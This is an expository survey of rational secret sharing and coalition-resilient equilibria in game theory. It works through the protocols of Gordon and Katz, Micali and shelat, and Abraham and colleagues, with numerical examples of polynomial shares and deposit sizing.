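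Guessing works slightly differently if the value in a test can equal the secret by chance. In the protocol of *Scalable Mechanisms for Rational Secret Sharing* (2012), a player caught cheating outputs the value from the current round. If the round is real with probability P, that value is correct with probability P + (1 − P)/N.

Abraham and colleagues build guessing into the payoffs by having every player output a value at the end and basing payoffs on whose outputs are correct. *Purely Rational Secret Sharing* (Micali and shelat, 2009) also distinguishes a wrong answer from no answer, because a wrong answer can be much worse. For example, if the secret is the combination of a safe that contains money and a bomb, entering the wrong combination might set off the bomb. Micali and shelat assume that a random guess has a negative expected payoff, so guessing is not a problem even when there are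 few possible secrets.

### The dispute over two players

Halpern and Teague's claim that 2-out-of-2 sharing has no practical mechanism is mistaken, but it would hold if the dealer could issue only real shares. Each player lacks one share, so a player who sends theirs hands over the secret at once. The other player then has no reason to reply, and the first step of deletion removes the strategies in which they do. After that, sending can only help the other player. Three players can run tests with real shares because one share alone is useless to the other two. With two players, a test in which only one of them sends would give the secret away.

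Gordon and Katz noticed that the model lets the dealer issue shares of a fake secret. This breaks the proof's assumption that players know when they are sending a useful share. In the example above, player 1 holds a 4 and doesn't know whether sending it will help player 2 recover the secret, 7, or a fake, 10. At β = 0.3, ignoring guesses, each player expects 0.9 from withholding and 1 from sending.

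The correction matters because many exchanges involve only two parties. Abraham and colleagues mention two millionaires comparing their wealth, and rival companies computing statistics from their combined databases. Such a computation is unfair if one party gets the result and stops before the other has it.

### Removing the dealer

The protocols described so far require the dealer to return for every iteration. Reyzin (2007), in *Rational Secret Sharing*, objects that a dealer who is still present could simply tell everyone the secret. Secret sharing is most useful when the dealer is unavailable during reconstruction.

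Gordon and Katz use secure multiparty computation so that the dealer is needed only once, to distribute signed shares of the real secret. At the start of each iteration, the players enter these shares into a joint computation, which checks the signatures and gives each player one new share. With probability β the new shares encode the real secret, and otherwise they encode a fake. The players then broadcast the new shares as before. A player who aborts the computation gains nothing, because they would have received only a single share from it and the others now refuse to continue.

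The new shares need signatures as well, or players could replace them with false ones. The dealer can also split the signing key among the players, so that the joint computation can sign each new share together with the iteration number. Including the number stops players from reusing old shares. The same method works for Halpern and Teague's protocol.

Abraham and colleagues explain in more detail how the players can toss the coin and refresh the shares. Each player enters a random number, and the iteration is real if the exclusive or of all the numbers is below a threshold. With ten-bit numbers and a threshold of 307, the probability of a real iteration is 307/1024, or about 0.3. A player cannot change this probability if at least one other player chooses a number at random.

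Each player also enters a random polynomial whose value at 0 is 0. Let g be the sum of these polynomials, f the dealer's original polynomial, and c a bit that is 1 in a real iteration and 0 in a test. The new shares are the values of c·f + g. In the two-player example, f = 8x + 7 gives the shares 4 and 1. If g = 2x, the new shares are 6 and 5 in a real iteration, which encode 2·6 − 5 = 7, and 2 and 4 in a test, which encode 2·2 − 4 = 0. The fake secret here is 0 rather than 10, so the players have to know that the real secret is not 0.

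Gordon and Katz call their method conceptually simple but inefficient because the players run a whole multiparty computation in every iteration. The computation needs either private channels between the players or cryptography that they cannot break in the time available. With only two players, the protocol must use cryptography, so the equilibrium is only approximate.

The same idea lets rational players compute other functions without a trusted party. They first run an ordinary multiparty computation that gives each of them a share of the result. Then they reconstruct the result through real and test iterations, using a fake value in the test iterations that the function can never output. This makes only the reconstruction fair. If players would lie about their inputs even to a trusted party, as in the exclusive-or example, they will lie here too.

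### Why rational players might still stay silent

The recommended protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but so is permanent silence. With two players and β = 0.3, silence is a strict best response to silence. A player who sends a share to a silent partner gives away the secret with probability 0.3 and gets −1 if that happens, so the expected payoff is −0.3 for sending and 0 for staying silent. Reyzin notes that a designer can recommend a protocol but cannot stop rational players from settling on a different equilibrium.

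Players who can talk beforehand have a good reason not to settle on silence, since silence gives them a payoff of 0 and the protocol gives them 1. Gordon and Katz add that when exactly m players take part, nobody prefers any other equilibrium to the recommended one. Micali and shelat reply that players may have mismatched beliefs and so not reach any equilibrium. If player 1 expects the protocol and player 2 expects silence, player 1 sends a share and player 2 doesn't, so player 2 may learn the secret alone.

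How serious this is depends on β. Suppose player 1 believes that player 2 will follow the protocol with probability r and will otherwise stay silent forever. Following the protocol is then worth r − β(1 − r) to player 1, while staying silent is worth 3βr. Following is better if

r > β / (1 − 2β).

At β = 0.3, player 1 has to be more than 75% confident in player 2. At β = 0.1, 12.5% is enough, but the players then need ten iterations on average instead of about three. Running more tests therefore makes the protocol much less sensitive to doubt, though no β makes it safe against a partner who is certain to stay silent.

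Micali and shelat want a protocol that depends only on the players' rationality, not on their beliefs about which equilibrium the others will choose. They design a two-player game in which iterated deletion, in any order, leaves each player with essentially one strategy. When both players follow these strategies, both learn the secret.

The game needs a special channel, made up of opaque envelopes and a third party who handles them. This party keeps no secrets, has no memory of earlier attempts, and only takes actions that everyone can watch. Micali and shelat compare it to a judge, whom people can trust to open envelopes in front of them even if they don't want to trust the judge with their secrets. Each use of the channel costs the players a small amount.

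The basic idea is easiest to see if the dealer can seal envelopes in a way nobody can imitate. The dealer picks two random strings whose exclusive or is the secret, assigns one to each player, and gives each player a supply of sealed envelopes containing that player's string. Each player hands an envelope to a third party, who opens the two together if both are genuine and otherwise destroys them. Neither player can see the other's string without revealing their own, so withholding an envelope brings no advantage. To keep the secret from onlookers, the dealer can combine it with a random string that only the two players know before splitting it.

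Micali and shelat could not find a way to imitate these special envelopes with ordinary ones and digital signatures, so their actual protocol is more complicated. The dealer prepares k pairs of envelopes for each player. In every pair, one envelope holds a piece of the secret and the other holds a decoy, and the player doesn't know which is which. The dealer also gives each player a sealed list of the other player's decoys. The third party opens the two lists and then the decoys. If any decoy doesn't match its list, the third party destroys everything still sealed. If they all match, the third party opens the remaining envelopes, and the players take the secret that most of the k pairs encode.

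To make the other player accept a false secret, a cheater has to alter the real pieces in at least about half of the pairs without touching a decoy. The chance of doing so is at most about 2^(−k/2). In the running example, cheating is worth at most 0.75 when k = 4.

The deletion argument starts with the case where the first attempt fails after the third party has opened the list of player 2's decoys. Player 2 would then know which envelopes contained real pieces and could alter them in any later attempt without detection. Strategies in which player 2 doesn't alter them are weakly dominated, so player 1 would have no hope of learning the secret and would stop paying to use the channel. Player 2 should therefore submit genuine envelopes the first time. Player 1 should then do the same, because player 1 would pay for a failed attempt and gain nothing from it.

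Micali and shelat's protocol is also much faster when the payoff for learning the secret alone is large. If learning it alone were worth 1,000,000 and learning it together were worth 1, Gordon and Katz's protocol would need more than a million iterations on average, while this one would need 40 pairs of envelopes and six rounds. Micali and shelat describe the earlier protocols as taking exponential time because the expected number of iterations grows in proportion to the payoffs, and therefore exponentially in the number of digits needed to write them down.

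Much of this improvement comes from the channel. With simultaneous broadcast, a player can always listen without sending, so only the fear of losing later iterations keeps them honest. Here the third party destroys the envelopes before a cheater can read them. Gordon and Katz had already criticised earlier protocols that used secure envelopes, because such envelopes seem hard to realise unless the players are in the same place. Kol and Naor's complaint about foolish strategies surviving doesn't apply to a game with essentially one surviving strategy, but players still have to trust each other to reason through several steps of deletion.

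Micali and shelat also point out that rational players may bargain over which protocol to run. A player who cares little about learning the secret along with the others might refuse to cooperate unless they accept a protocol that lets that player learn it alone 99 times out of 100. Micali and shelat assume that the payoffs allow only one outcome of this bargaining, and acknowledge that without such an assumption it may be impossible to guarantee that everyone learns the secret.

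## What a k-resilient equilibrium is

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone, but two players who deviate together may still gain. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, illustrates this with a game in which each player chooses 0 or 1:

- If everyone plays 0, each player gets 1.
- If exactly two players play 1, those two get 2 and the others get 0.
- In every other case, everyone gets 0.

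Suppose five players all choose 0 and each gets a payoff of 1. A player who switches to 1 alone gets a payoff of 0, so everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium. But if two players switch together, each of them gets 2, so the equilibrium is 1-resilient but not 2-resilient.

### The 2006 definition

Abraham and colleagues define k-resilience through what a whole group can achieve. Let C be a coalition, meaning any non-empty set of players. We write σ_C for the strategies that σ recommends to the members of C, and σ_−C for the strategies of everyone else. Then σ_C is a group best response to σ_−C if, for every joint alternative τ_C and every member i of C,

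Uᵢ(σ_−C, σ_C) ≥ Uᵢ(σ_−C, τ_C).

A joint strategy σ is a k-resilient equilibrium if σ_C is a group best response to σ_−C for every coalition C of at most k players.

A protocol is a k-resilient equilibrium if no coalition of up to k players can raise any member's expected payoff by agreeing on a different plan while everyone else follows the protocol. If even one member can gain, the protocol is not k-resilient, even if the other members lose. When k = 1, this is the definition of Nash equilibrium.

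We only need to check coalitions of exactly k players. A larger coalition can do anything a smaller one inside it can, because the extra members can follow the protocol. With five players and k = 2, there are ten pairs to check.

A k-resilient equilibrium need not be a good outcome. In Halpern's game with five players, everyone playing 1 is a 3-resilient equilibrium, yet everyone gets 0. If three players deviate, the other two still play 1. A deviator who plays 1 gets 0 because at least three players are then playing 1, and a deviator who plays 0 also gets 0. Abraham and colleagues therefore require a k-resilient mechanism for a particular purpose to produce the right outcome as well as have a k-resilient equilibrium. In secret sharing, the right outcome is that everyone learns the secret.

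A k-resilient equilibrium also does not protect players outside the coalition. If one player switches from 0 to 1 when everyone else plays 0, that player gains nothing, but each of the others loses their payoff of 1. A separate condition, t-immunity, deals with this kind of harm. Brice studies a related condition in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2025), under which no coalition can harm an outsider without also harming one of its own members.

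Abraham and colleagues call a joint strategy strongly resilient if it is k-resilient for every k up to n − 1. The definition excludes k = n, which would require every player to get their highest payoff in the whole game at the same time. In the running example, each player would have to learn the secret while others did not, which is impossible.

### Whether every member has to gain

In the all-gain version of k-resilience, a deviation counts only if every member of the coalition gains. Suppose that players 1 and 2 play 1 in Halpern's game and the other three play 0. Players 1 and 2 get 2 each, the highest payoff in the game, so they cannot gain from any deviation. The other three cannot gain by deviating on their own, because if any of them plays 1, at least three players do. This joint strategy therefore satisfies the all-gain version for coalitions of every size. But it is not 2-resilient,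 because if players 1 and 3 swap moves, player 3's payoff rises from 0 to 2 while player 1's falls from 2 to 0.

Abraham and colleagues give three reasons for counting such a swap even though player 1 seems to have no incentive to take part. Player 3 may have hijacked player 1's computer, so that player 1 has no say. Player 3 may also threaten player 1, or gain enough from a deviation to pay player 1 to go along with it.

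Hijacking and threats fit this example, but side payments don't. Player 3 gains exactly what player 1 loses, so no payment can leave both of them better off. Side payments can make every member of a coalition better off only if the coalition's total payoff rises. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) compares equilibrium concepts that differ in this respect. The table shows which deviations by two players count under each condition.

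| Changes in the two payoffs | At least one member gains (2006) | The total rises | One gains and nobody loses | Every member gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| +1 and 0 | Counts | Counts | Counts | No |
| +2 and −1 | Counts | Counts | No | No |
| +2 and −2 | Counts | No | No | No |

The 2006 definition counts the most deviations, so it is the hardest to satisfy. Abraham and colleagues chose it to prove that resilient protocols exist, since a protocol that satisfies the strictest definition also satisfies the weaker ones. They acknowledge that a more detailed model would include threats and side payments in the payoffs, and that everyone in the coalition would then gain. With the stricter definition, the designer doesn't need to know what threats and payments are possible.

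Laraki (2009), in *Coalitional Equilibria of Strategic Games*, calls the one-member condition "too demanding" because a deviation counts even if every other member of the coalition loses. Laraki traces the condition to a 1957 book by Claude Berge, who applied it to coalitions of all players but one. Since larger coalitions can do everything that smaller ones can, Berge's condition is the same as strong resilience. The objection is reasonable if each player makes their own decisions, but weaker for computer networks, where one attacker may control several machines and care about the payoff of only one.

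The names for these versions are easy to confuse. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2008), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, use "k-resilient" for the all-gain version and "strongly k-resilient" for the 2006 definition. Halpern's slides for a talk on the 2006 work of Abraham and colleagues also describe k-resilience in its all-gain form. *Social Optimality Does Not Imply Coalitional Stability in Unweighted Max-k-Cut Games* (2026) uses "r-strong equilibrium" for the all-gain version, where r is the largest coalition size.

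The all-gain version is the better choice for impossibility results, because if no protocol meets this weaker condition, none meets the stronger one. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern use it this way when they describe games in which a trusted mediator can achieve an equilibrium that meets the 2006 definition, but the players cannot reproduce it by talking among themselves, even if the result only has to meet the all-gain version.

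### Strong and coalition-proof equilibria

Aumann introduced the strong equilibrium in 1959. It requires that no coalition of any size can deviate in a way that benefits all its members. This is the all-gain version of k-resilience with no limit on coalition size.

Neither strong equilibrium nor 2-resilience implies the other. In Halpern's five-player game, having players 1 and 2 play 1 while the rest play 0 is a strong equilibrium but is not 2-resilient. Everyone playing 1 is 2-resilient, and even 3-resilient, but it is not a strong equilibrium, because all five players could switch to 0 and each get a payoff of 1.

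Nash proved that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but an equilibrium that also withstands deviations by coalitions may not exist. Liu and colleagues show this with the prisoner's dilemma. The game below uses their payoffs multiplied by five.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, so a player who cooperates with any positive probability can gain by always defecting. The only remaining candidate is for both to defect, but then the two players can gain together by cooperating, which raises both payoffs from 1 to 3. The game therefore has no 2-resilient equilibrium, in either the 2006 or the all-gain version. Liu and colleagues show that this remains true if a shared random signal coordinates the players' choices.

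An agreement to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma is unstable, because each player could get 5 by breaking it. Moreno and Wooders (1996) consider strong equilibrium too demanding because it requires an agreement to withstand even deviations that are themselves unstable. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, consider players who can talk freely but cannot make binding promises. In their coalition-proof equilibrium, a deviation counts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no smaller group within the deviating coalition could gain from a further self-enforcing deviation. Mutual defection is coalition-proof, because the pair's plan to cooperate is not self-enforcing.

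Liu and colleagues prove that a three-player game may not have even a coalition-proof equilibrium, even with a shared random signal. Suppose three people divide a prize worth 1. Each person names a partner and a division, and if two people name each other and the same division, they receive the prize and divide it that way. In any Nash equilibrium, some two of the three get at most 2/3 between them. These two can agree to share the whole prize so that both get more. Neither can then do better alone, because each could already have accepted anything the third person was offering. The deviation is therefore self-enforcing, so no Nash equilibrium of this game is coalition-proof.

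The self-enforcement test is also limited because it covers only further deviations within the original coalition. In this example, it leaves out the possibility that the third person tempts one of the two deviators away with a better offer.

Which deviations should count depends on whether a coalition's members can be forced to follow a plan. If they can only make promises, it makes sense to ignore plans that they would break. But an attacker who has hijacked two computers can make both follow a plan even when one would do better by abandoning it. The 2006 definition covers this case because it considers every deviation, whether self-enforcing or not.

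Because k-resilient equilibria may not exist, a designer has to choose the rules of the game carefully. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player who defects incurs a penalty of 3. The highest possible payoff is then 3, and both players get it by cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes 2-resilient. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) proves that contracts made before play can make joint cooperation a strong equilibrium in an n-player prisoner's dilemma. Designers of secret-sharing protocols can similarly shape the game by choosing what shares and messages the players exchange.

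If the game is fixed, Liu and colleagues suggest settling for the joint strategy that comes closest to stability, meaning the one that minimises the largest gain per member that any coalition can get by deviating. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best option is to toss a fair coin to decide which player cooperates while the other defects. Each player then expects 2.5. A player who decides before the toss to defect regardless expects 3. If both decide to cooperate regardless, each also expects 3. No coalition can gain more than 0.5 per member. If both players cooperate without a toss, either can gain 2 by defecting, and if both defect, they can gain 2 each by cooperating.

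### When coalition members can talk

The 2006 definition lets coalition members agree on a joint strategy, but they may also want to exchange information while they play. Exchanging information can destroy an equilibrium, as Abraham, Dolev and Halpern show with a four-player game.

Players 1 and 2 each learn a private random bit at the start. Players 3 and 4 each either pass or guess player 1's bit. Passing gives a payoff of 1, a correct guess gives 5, and a wrong guess gives −5. Players 1 and 2 make no choices that matter. They both get player 3's payoff if player 2's bit is 0, and player 4's payoff if it is 1.

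If the players cannot talk, players 3 and 4 should pass. A guess is right half the time, so its expected payoff is 0, compared with 1 for passing. Coordinating their guesses doesn't help, because neither knows anything about player 1's bit. When both pass, everyone gets 1, and no coalition can improve on this for any of its members.

Now suppose player 1 can send player 3 a private message. Player 1 reveals the bit, so player 3 guesses correctly and gets 5. Player 1 also gets 5 if player 2's bit is 0, and otherwise gets 1, like player 4, for an expected payoff of 3. Both members of the coalition gain, so passing is no longer a 2-resilient equilibrium, even in the all-gain version. Player 2's expected payoff is also 3, although player 2 did nothing.

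(The original game has another action, PUNISH, which any player can choose and which gives everyone −1. The example is clearer without it, because player 1 could use it to cancel wrong guesses. If player 3 always guessed 0 and player 1 chose PUNISH whenever the bit was 1, player 3 would expect a payoff of 2 without any messages.)

Letting players talk can remove an equilibrium, even though extra communication often creates new ones. Here only the deviators use the extra channel. Player 1 stays silent in the equilibrium, which was stable only because player 1 had no way to talk.

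Abraham and colleagues amend the definition accordingly. For a game Γ, let Γ + CT(C) be the same game with private channels added between the members of C. (CT stands for cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send.) The amended 2006 definition requires that, for every coalition C of at most k players, every member i of C, and every joint strategy τ_C that the coalition could use in Γ + CT(C),

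Uᵢ(Γ + CT(C); σ_−C, τ_C) ≤ Uᵢ(Γ; σ).

The all-gain version requires only that the inequality hold for at least one member of C. In both versions, the payoffs are what the members would expect if they pooled their private information. This matters in secret sharing because each player's share is private information, and two conspirators can show each other their shares before deciding what to do.

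The amendment makes no difference if the original game already lets players send each other private messages, but it matters if they can communicate only with a mediator or only through a public channel. An equilibrium that holds only because colluding players cannot communicate privately would fail if the players replaced the mediator with a protocol in which they talk to each other.

### Which coalitions to count

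Abraham and colleagues limit the size of coalitions because large ones are hard to form and coordinate. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern add that the right limit may depend on the payoffs. Slides about Abraham and colleagues' work give airline ticket pricing and unions as examples of collusion in practice. Size is a good measure of difficulty for airlines, since a secret agreement becomes harder to maintain as more companies join, but unions can coordinate thousands of people. Hijacking also weakens the case for a size limit, because someone who finds a flaw in a widely used program may be able to take over many computers as easily as one.

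Coalition size is still a natural measure in m-out-of-n secret sharing, where all shares are equally useful. Suppose all five players in a 3-out-of-5 scheme broadcast their shares in a single round. If two stay silent, the other three shares still reveal the secret to everyone. If three stay silent, the two who broadcast cannot recover the secret, while the silent players learn it and each get a payoff of 3 instead of 1. Any three players can gain this way, so the joint strategy is 2-resilient but not 3-resilient.

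In other settings, it matters who the members are. Laraki replaces the limit on size with a list of permissible coalitions, and calls a joint strategy a coalitional equilibrium if no coalition on the list can deviate in a way that benefits all its members. This is Nash equilibrium if the list contains only single players, and strong equilibrium if it contains every coalition. Laraki's examples of coalitions the list can omit include the extreme left with the extreme right in a vote, and firms that operate in different regions.

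One useful kind of list divides the players into separate groups and permits any coalition within a group. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 work in one office and players 4 and 5 in another, with no contact between the offices. The list then includes the coalition of players 1, 2 and 3, which is too large for 2-resilience to cover, but excludes players 1 and 4, a pair that 2-resilience does cover. If a 3-out-of-5 scheme asks all five players to broadcast their shares, the first office can profit by staying silent. This could not happen if no office had more than two players. A dealer who knows who can talk to whom may therefore be able to use a simpler protocol, but the guarantee fails if the dealer has missed a connection.

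*On existence of equilibrium under social coalition structures* mentions limited communication, coordination problems and institutional rules as reasons to restrict which coalitions count. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) suggests Laraki's definition as one of the most suitable for groups that deviate in a network. It leaves open whether such groups would share their information, which was decisive in the guessing game.

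A player's position in a network can matter more than the size of a coalition. Suppose the dealer in a 3-out-of-5 scheme has direct connections only to players 1 and 2, and sends all five shares through them without encryption. At least one of them handles three or more shares and can recover the secret alone. In *Cryptographic Rational Secret Sharing Schemes over General Networks*, the dealer and the players instead send their messages along several routes that have no intermediate players in common, so that recipients can compare copies and detect changes. The paper defines resilience against all coalitions with certain positions in the network, whatever their size, and shows that a k-resilient protocol may also withstand some coalitions of more than k players.

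In *When One Leak Pays Forever* (September 2026), Lin, Yu and colleagues treat a coalition as a single player. They assume that payoffs are transferable, meaning that members can divide their total gain however they like. A deviation is then worthwhile exactly when it raises the coalition's total payoff, regardless of which member gains at first.

Their main application is a committee that protects transactions waiting to enter a blockchain. Users encrypt their transactions so that traders cannot exploit them before the network settles their order. Any k of the n committee members can together decrypt the transactions early and sell the information. To deter this, each member leaves a deposit that they lose if they take part in a leak.

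The size of the deposit depends heavily on the definition. Suppose three members can sell the information for 6, and the buyer pays the whole amount to one of them. In the all-gain version without transfers, no deposit is needed, because the other two members never gain. With transfers, the three deposits must total at least 6, so each member must put down 2. Under the 2006 definition, not even the member who receives the money may gain, so each deposit must be 6.

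Lin and colleagues consider all coalitions of k or more members, since smaller ones cannot decrypt anything. An upper limit on coalition size would make no sense here. The coalition with the highest value per member determines the deposit, and it need not be the smallest. Suppose that three members can earn 6, four can earn 10 and five can earn 11. That is 2, 2.5 and 2.2 per member, so the deposit has to be 2.5. If the same key also protects later transactions, the earnings include everything that the buyer can still decrypt with it.

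This calculation assumes that everyone who shares in the profit also loses a deposit. Lin and colleagues note that investigators might identify only the members whose key shares the coalition used. Four members could then leak using only three members' shares, lose three deposits worth 7.5 in total and divide the remaining 2.5. To prevent this, three deposits would have to cover the largest coalition's earnings, so each deposit would rise to 11/3, or about 3.67. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that their threshold is only a benchmark if coalition members cannot transfer money to one another, because the coalition then has no single payoff to maximise.

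## Secret reconstruction that withstands coalitions

Gordon and Katz's protocol deters a single player from withholding a share. In 2006, Abraham and colleagues designed a similar protocol that also deters coalitions. It is k-resilient for every k below the threshold m, so with n-out-of-n sharing it withstands a coalition of all but one player.

They first describe the protocol with a mediator, a trusted party that collects private messages from the players and sends each of them advice. Their mediator is more complicated than one that simply announces the secret, but it has the advantage that the players can later replace it with a computation of their own.

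### The protocol with a mediator

The dealer shares the secret with a polynomial f of degree at most m − 1 and signs each share. Everyone knows that the secret f(0) is not 0. The players send their signed shares to the mediator, who rebuilds f. The protocol then runs in stages, each of which is either real or a test:

1. The mediator draws a bit c, which is 1 with probability α and 0 otherwise, and a random polynomial g of degree at most m − 1 with g(0) = 0.
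2. The mediator computes h = c·f + g and privately sends each player i the value h(i).
3. All players send their values to each other simultaneously.
4. Each player checks that every value has arrived and that they all lie on one polynomial of degree at most m − 1. If not, the player stops for good. Otherwise, the player computes h(0). If it is not 0, it is the secret, and the player outputs it and stops. If it is 0, the stage was a test, and the player sends the mediator an acknowledgement.

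The mediator starts a new stage only if every player acknowledges the last one.

In 3-out-of-3 sharing modulo 11, the polynomial f = x² + 4x + 7 gives the secret 7 and the shares 1, 8 and 6. Suppose the mediator draws g = 2x² + x, whose values at 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 10 and 10. In a real stage, the players receive 4, 7 and 5 and compute 3·4 − 3·7 + 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. In a test, they receive 3, 10 and 10 and compute 3·3 − 3·10 + 10 = −11, which is 0 modulo 11.

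A coalition of fewer than m players cannot tell the two cases apart before the exchange, even if its members pool all their information. The polynomial g has m − 1 random coefficients, so its values at any m − 1 players are independent and uniformly random. Adding these values to those of c·f hides c completely. Players 1 and 2 in the example are as likely to receive 4 and 7 in a test as in a real stage.

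### Why deviating doesn't pay

A coalition can deviate before the exchange by sending the mediator a false share, sending none, or refusing to acknowledge a stage. The signatures expose false shares. In each case the mediator stops and nobody learns the secret, so in the running example the coalition's members get a payoff of 0 instead of 1.

Withholding a value during the exchange is more tempting, because the coalition still receives the outsiders' values. As in Gordon and Katz's protocol, the members learn the secret alone if the stage is real, but end the game with nothing if it is a test. Write u(all) for a player's payoff when everyone learns the secret, u(none) for the payoff when nobody does, and u(best) for the highest payoff the player can get in any outcome. Withholding brings no gain if

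α·u(best) + (1 − α)·u(none) ≤ u(all),

which rearranges to

α ≤ (u(all) − u(none)) / (u(best) − u(none)).

In the running example, this is (1 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 1/3, so the players need three stages on average. Larger coalitions don't require a smaller α because they are no better at recognising a real stage. But the bound must hold for every player, so the most tempted player determines α. If one player valued learning the secret alone at 10 instead of 3, α could be at most 1/10.

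The payoffs in this bound include the value of guessing, which lowers the bound as before. Abraham and colleagues also allow for players who coordinate their guesses. Players who guess the same number are right or wrong together, but if they guess different numbers, at most one is right. The bound uses whichever pattern is best for the player in question.

Coalition members can also send false values, but some lies have no effect. Suppose players 1 and 2 each add 1 to their values in the real stage above, sending 5 and 8 instead of 4 and 7. Player 3 computes 3·5 − 3·8 + 5 = −4, which still gives the secret, 7. If players 1 and 2 do the same in a test, player 3 still gets 0.

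Abraham and colleagues call such a lie a compatible response. In general, a coalition C that sends xᵢ instead of h(i) gives a compatible response if some polynomial q of degree at most m − 1 satisfies

- q(i) = xᵢ − h(i) for every member i of C, and
- q(i) = 0 for every player i outside C, and also q(0) = 0.

The players then reconstruct h + q, which has the same value at 0 as h. Small coalitions cannot tell such lies. A polynomial of degree at most m − 1 that is not 0 everywhere has at most m − 1 zeros, and q must have one at 0 and one for each outsider. The coalition must therefore have at least n − m + 2 members. In the example, two players can tell a compatible lie but one cannot.

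Any other lie works much like withholding. If only player 1 adds 1 to its value in the real stage, the others compute 3·5 − 3·7 + 5 = −1 and output 10 as the secret, while player 1 can undo the change and find 7. In a test, the same lie makes the others compute 3·4 − 3·10 + 10 = −8, so they output 3 and stop, and player 1 learns nothing. When n is larger than m, the false values may not fit any polynomial, in which case the others also stop. The coalition again gains only if the stage is real, so the same bound on α deters it.

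These arguments establish k-resilience for every k < m. Abraham and colleagues also use a sufficient condition from Halpern and Teague to show that the protocol survives iterated deletion, although Kol and Naor's objections to that test apply here too.

### How the protocol depends on coalition size

The threat to stop is essential only when the outsiders can't recover the secret without the coalition's values. If the threshold is low enough that they can, the protocol can be faster. Abraham and colleagues distinguish three cases, which we can illustrate with seven players.

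Suppose first that k = 2 and m = 3. The true polynomial h has degree at most 2 and fits at least the five values that the outsiders send. Any other polynomial of degree at most 2 agrees with h for at most two outsiders, so even if it also fits the two false values, it fits at most four of the seven. The players can therefore identify h as the only polynomial of degree at most 2 that fits at least five values. This is the standard decoding method for Reed–Solomon codes, which computers use to correct errors in stored data, and it works whenever k < m ≤ n − 2k.

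Since a coalition cannot keep the secret from outsiders by staying silent or lying, the designer doesn't need to know the players' payoffs, only that they never prefer not to learn the secret. Halpern and Teague had left open whether one protocol could work for all payoffs, even for k = 1. The new protocol needs no cryptography and takes two stages on average with α = 1/2. It is 2-resilient even if every stage is real, so the players could finish in one stage. Abraham and colleagues include test stages only because a protocol with a known last round does not survive iterated deletion, so a designer who rejects that criterion can leave them out.

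Now let k = 3 and m = 4. The four outsiders have enough correct values to recover h, but they may not know which values are correct. If players 1, 2 and 3 add the values of (x − 4)(x − 5)(x − 6) to their own, the values from players 1 to 6 all lie on one false polynomial, while only the values from players 4 to 7 lie on h. Choosing the polynomial that fits the most values would then give the wrong secret.

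To prevent this, the mediator sends extra data with which players can check each other's values, using a method due to Rabin and Ben-Or. For each pair of players i and j, the mediator gives i a random number y and gives j a random number b together with

c = b·h(i) + y.

(This c is unrelated to the bit that makes a stage real.) Player i must send j both h(i) and y, and j checks that they satisfy the equation. Suppose that, modulo 11, h(1) = 4, y = 2 and b = 3, so c = 3·4 + 2 = 14, which reduces to 3. If player 1 wants to send 5 instead of 4, the matching y is 3 − 3·5 = −12, which reduces to 10. But player 1 doesn't know b, and each of its eleven possible values would require a different y, so j accepts the lie with probability 1/11.

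Let β be the probability that a lie goes undetected, and let half the stages be real. If the outsiders detect a lie in a real stage, they discard the false value and everyone still learns the secret. If they detect it in a test, they stop and nobody does. A lie therefore has an expected payoff of at most

½(1 − β)·u(all) + ½(1 − β)·u(none) + β·u(best).

This is less than u(all) if

β < (u(all) − u(none)) / (2u(best) − u(all) − u(none)).

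In the running example, β must be below 1/5. Abraham and colleagues' paper gives this bound as a maximum over the players, but their proof needs the inequality to hold for each player, so the correct bound is the minimum. If one player valued learning alone at 100, for example, β would have to be below 1/199.

The dealer and mediator can make β as small as they like by calculating modulo a larger prime. A larger prime also compensates for the several chances a coalition may get to fool someone, since each outsider checks every value separately. With a smaller β, more of the stages can be real. If 90% are real, the same calculation for the running example requires β < 1/21, and the players need only about 1.1 stages on average.

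Finally, let k = 6 and m = 7. The one player outside the coalition can't recover anything without the coalition's values, so correcting or discarding false values doesn't help. Only the risk of ending the game in a test keeps the coalition honest, and α can be at most 1/3. 2-out-of-2 sharing falls under the same case.

| | k = 2, m = 3 | k = 3, m = 4 | k = 6, m = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General condition | k < m ≤ n − 2k | k < m ≤ n − k | k < m ≤ n |
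| Correct values from outsiders | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Response to false values | Correct them | Detect and discard them | Stop |
| Payoffs must be known | No | Yes, to set β | Yes, to set α |
| Average number of stages | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The difference between the last two columns grows quickly with the temptation to cheat. If learning the secret alone were worth 1,000,000, the protocol for k = 6 would need a million stages on average, while the protocol for k = 3 would still need two stages. For k = 3, β would have to be below about one in two million, which requires only 21-bit numbers.

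If the application fixes m, a higher threshold makes it harder for a coalition to recover the secret, but also harder for the other players to recover it without the coalition's shares. In 5-out-of-7 sharing, the players can correct false values from one player and detect them from two. Against coalitions of three or four, they have to rely on the threat to stop the protocol.

### Replacing the mediator

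The players can replace the mediator with secure multiparty computation, using the joint coin toss and random polynomials described earlier. The computation also checks that each player's random polynomial is 0 at 0. To keep the values of h private, each player enters a random string of bits as a mask, and the computation publishes the exclusive or of each h(i) with player i's mask. Suppose h(1) is 4, or 0100 in binary, and player 1's mask is 1001. Everyone sees 1101, but only player 1 can remove the mask and recover 0100. After recovering their values, the players send each other acknowledgements and exchange the values only if everyone has acknowledged.

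According to slides on the work of Abraham and colleagues, using multiparty computation here is not circular, even though it relies on secret sharing to reveal its own output. The computation gives a coalition at most k unmasked values of h, and when k < m these are just random numbers. So a coalition gains nothing by getting its output first and then blocking everyone else's.

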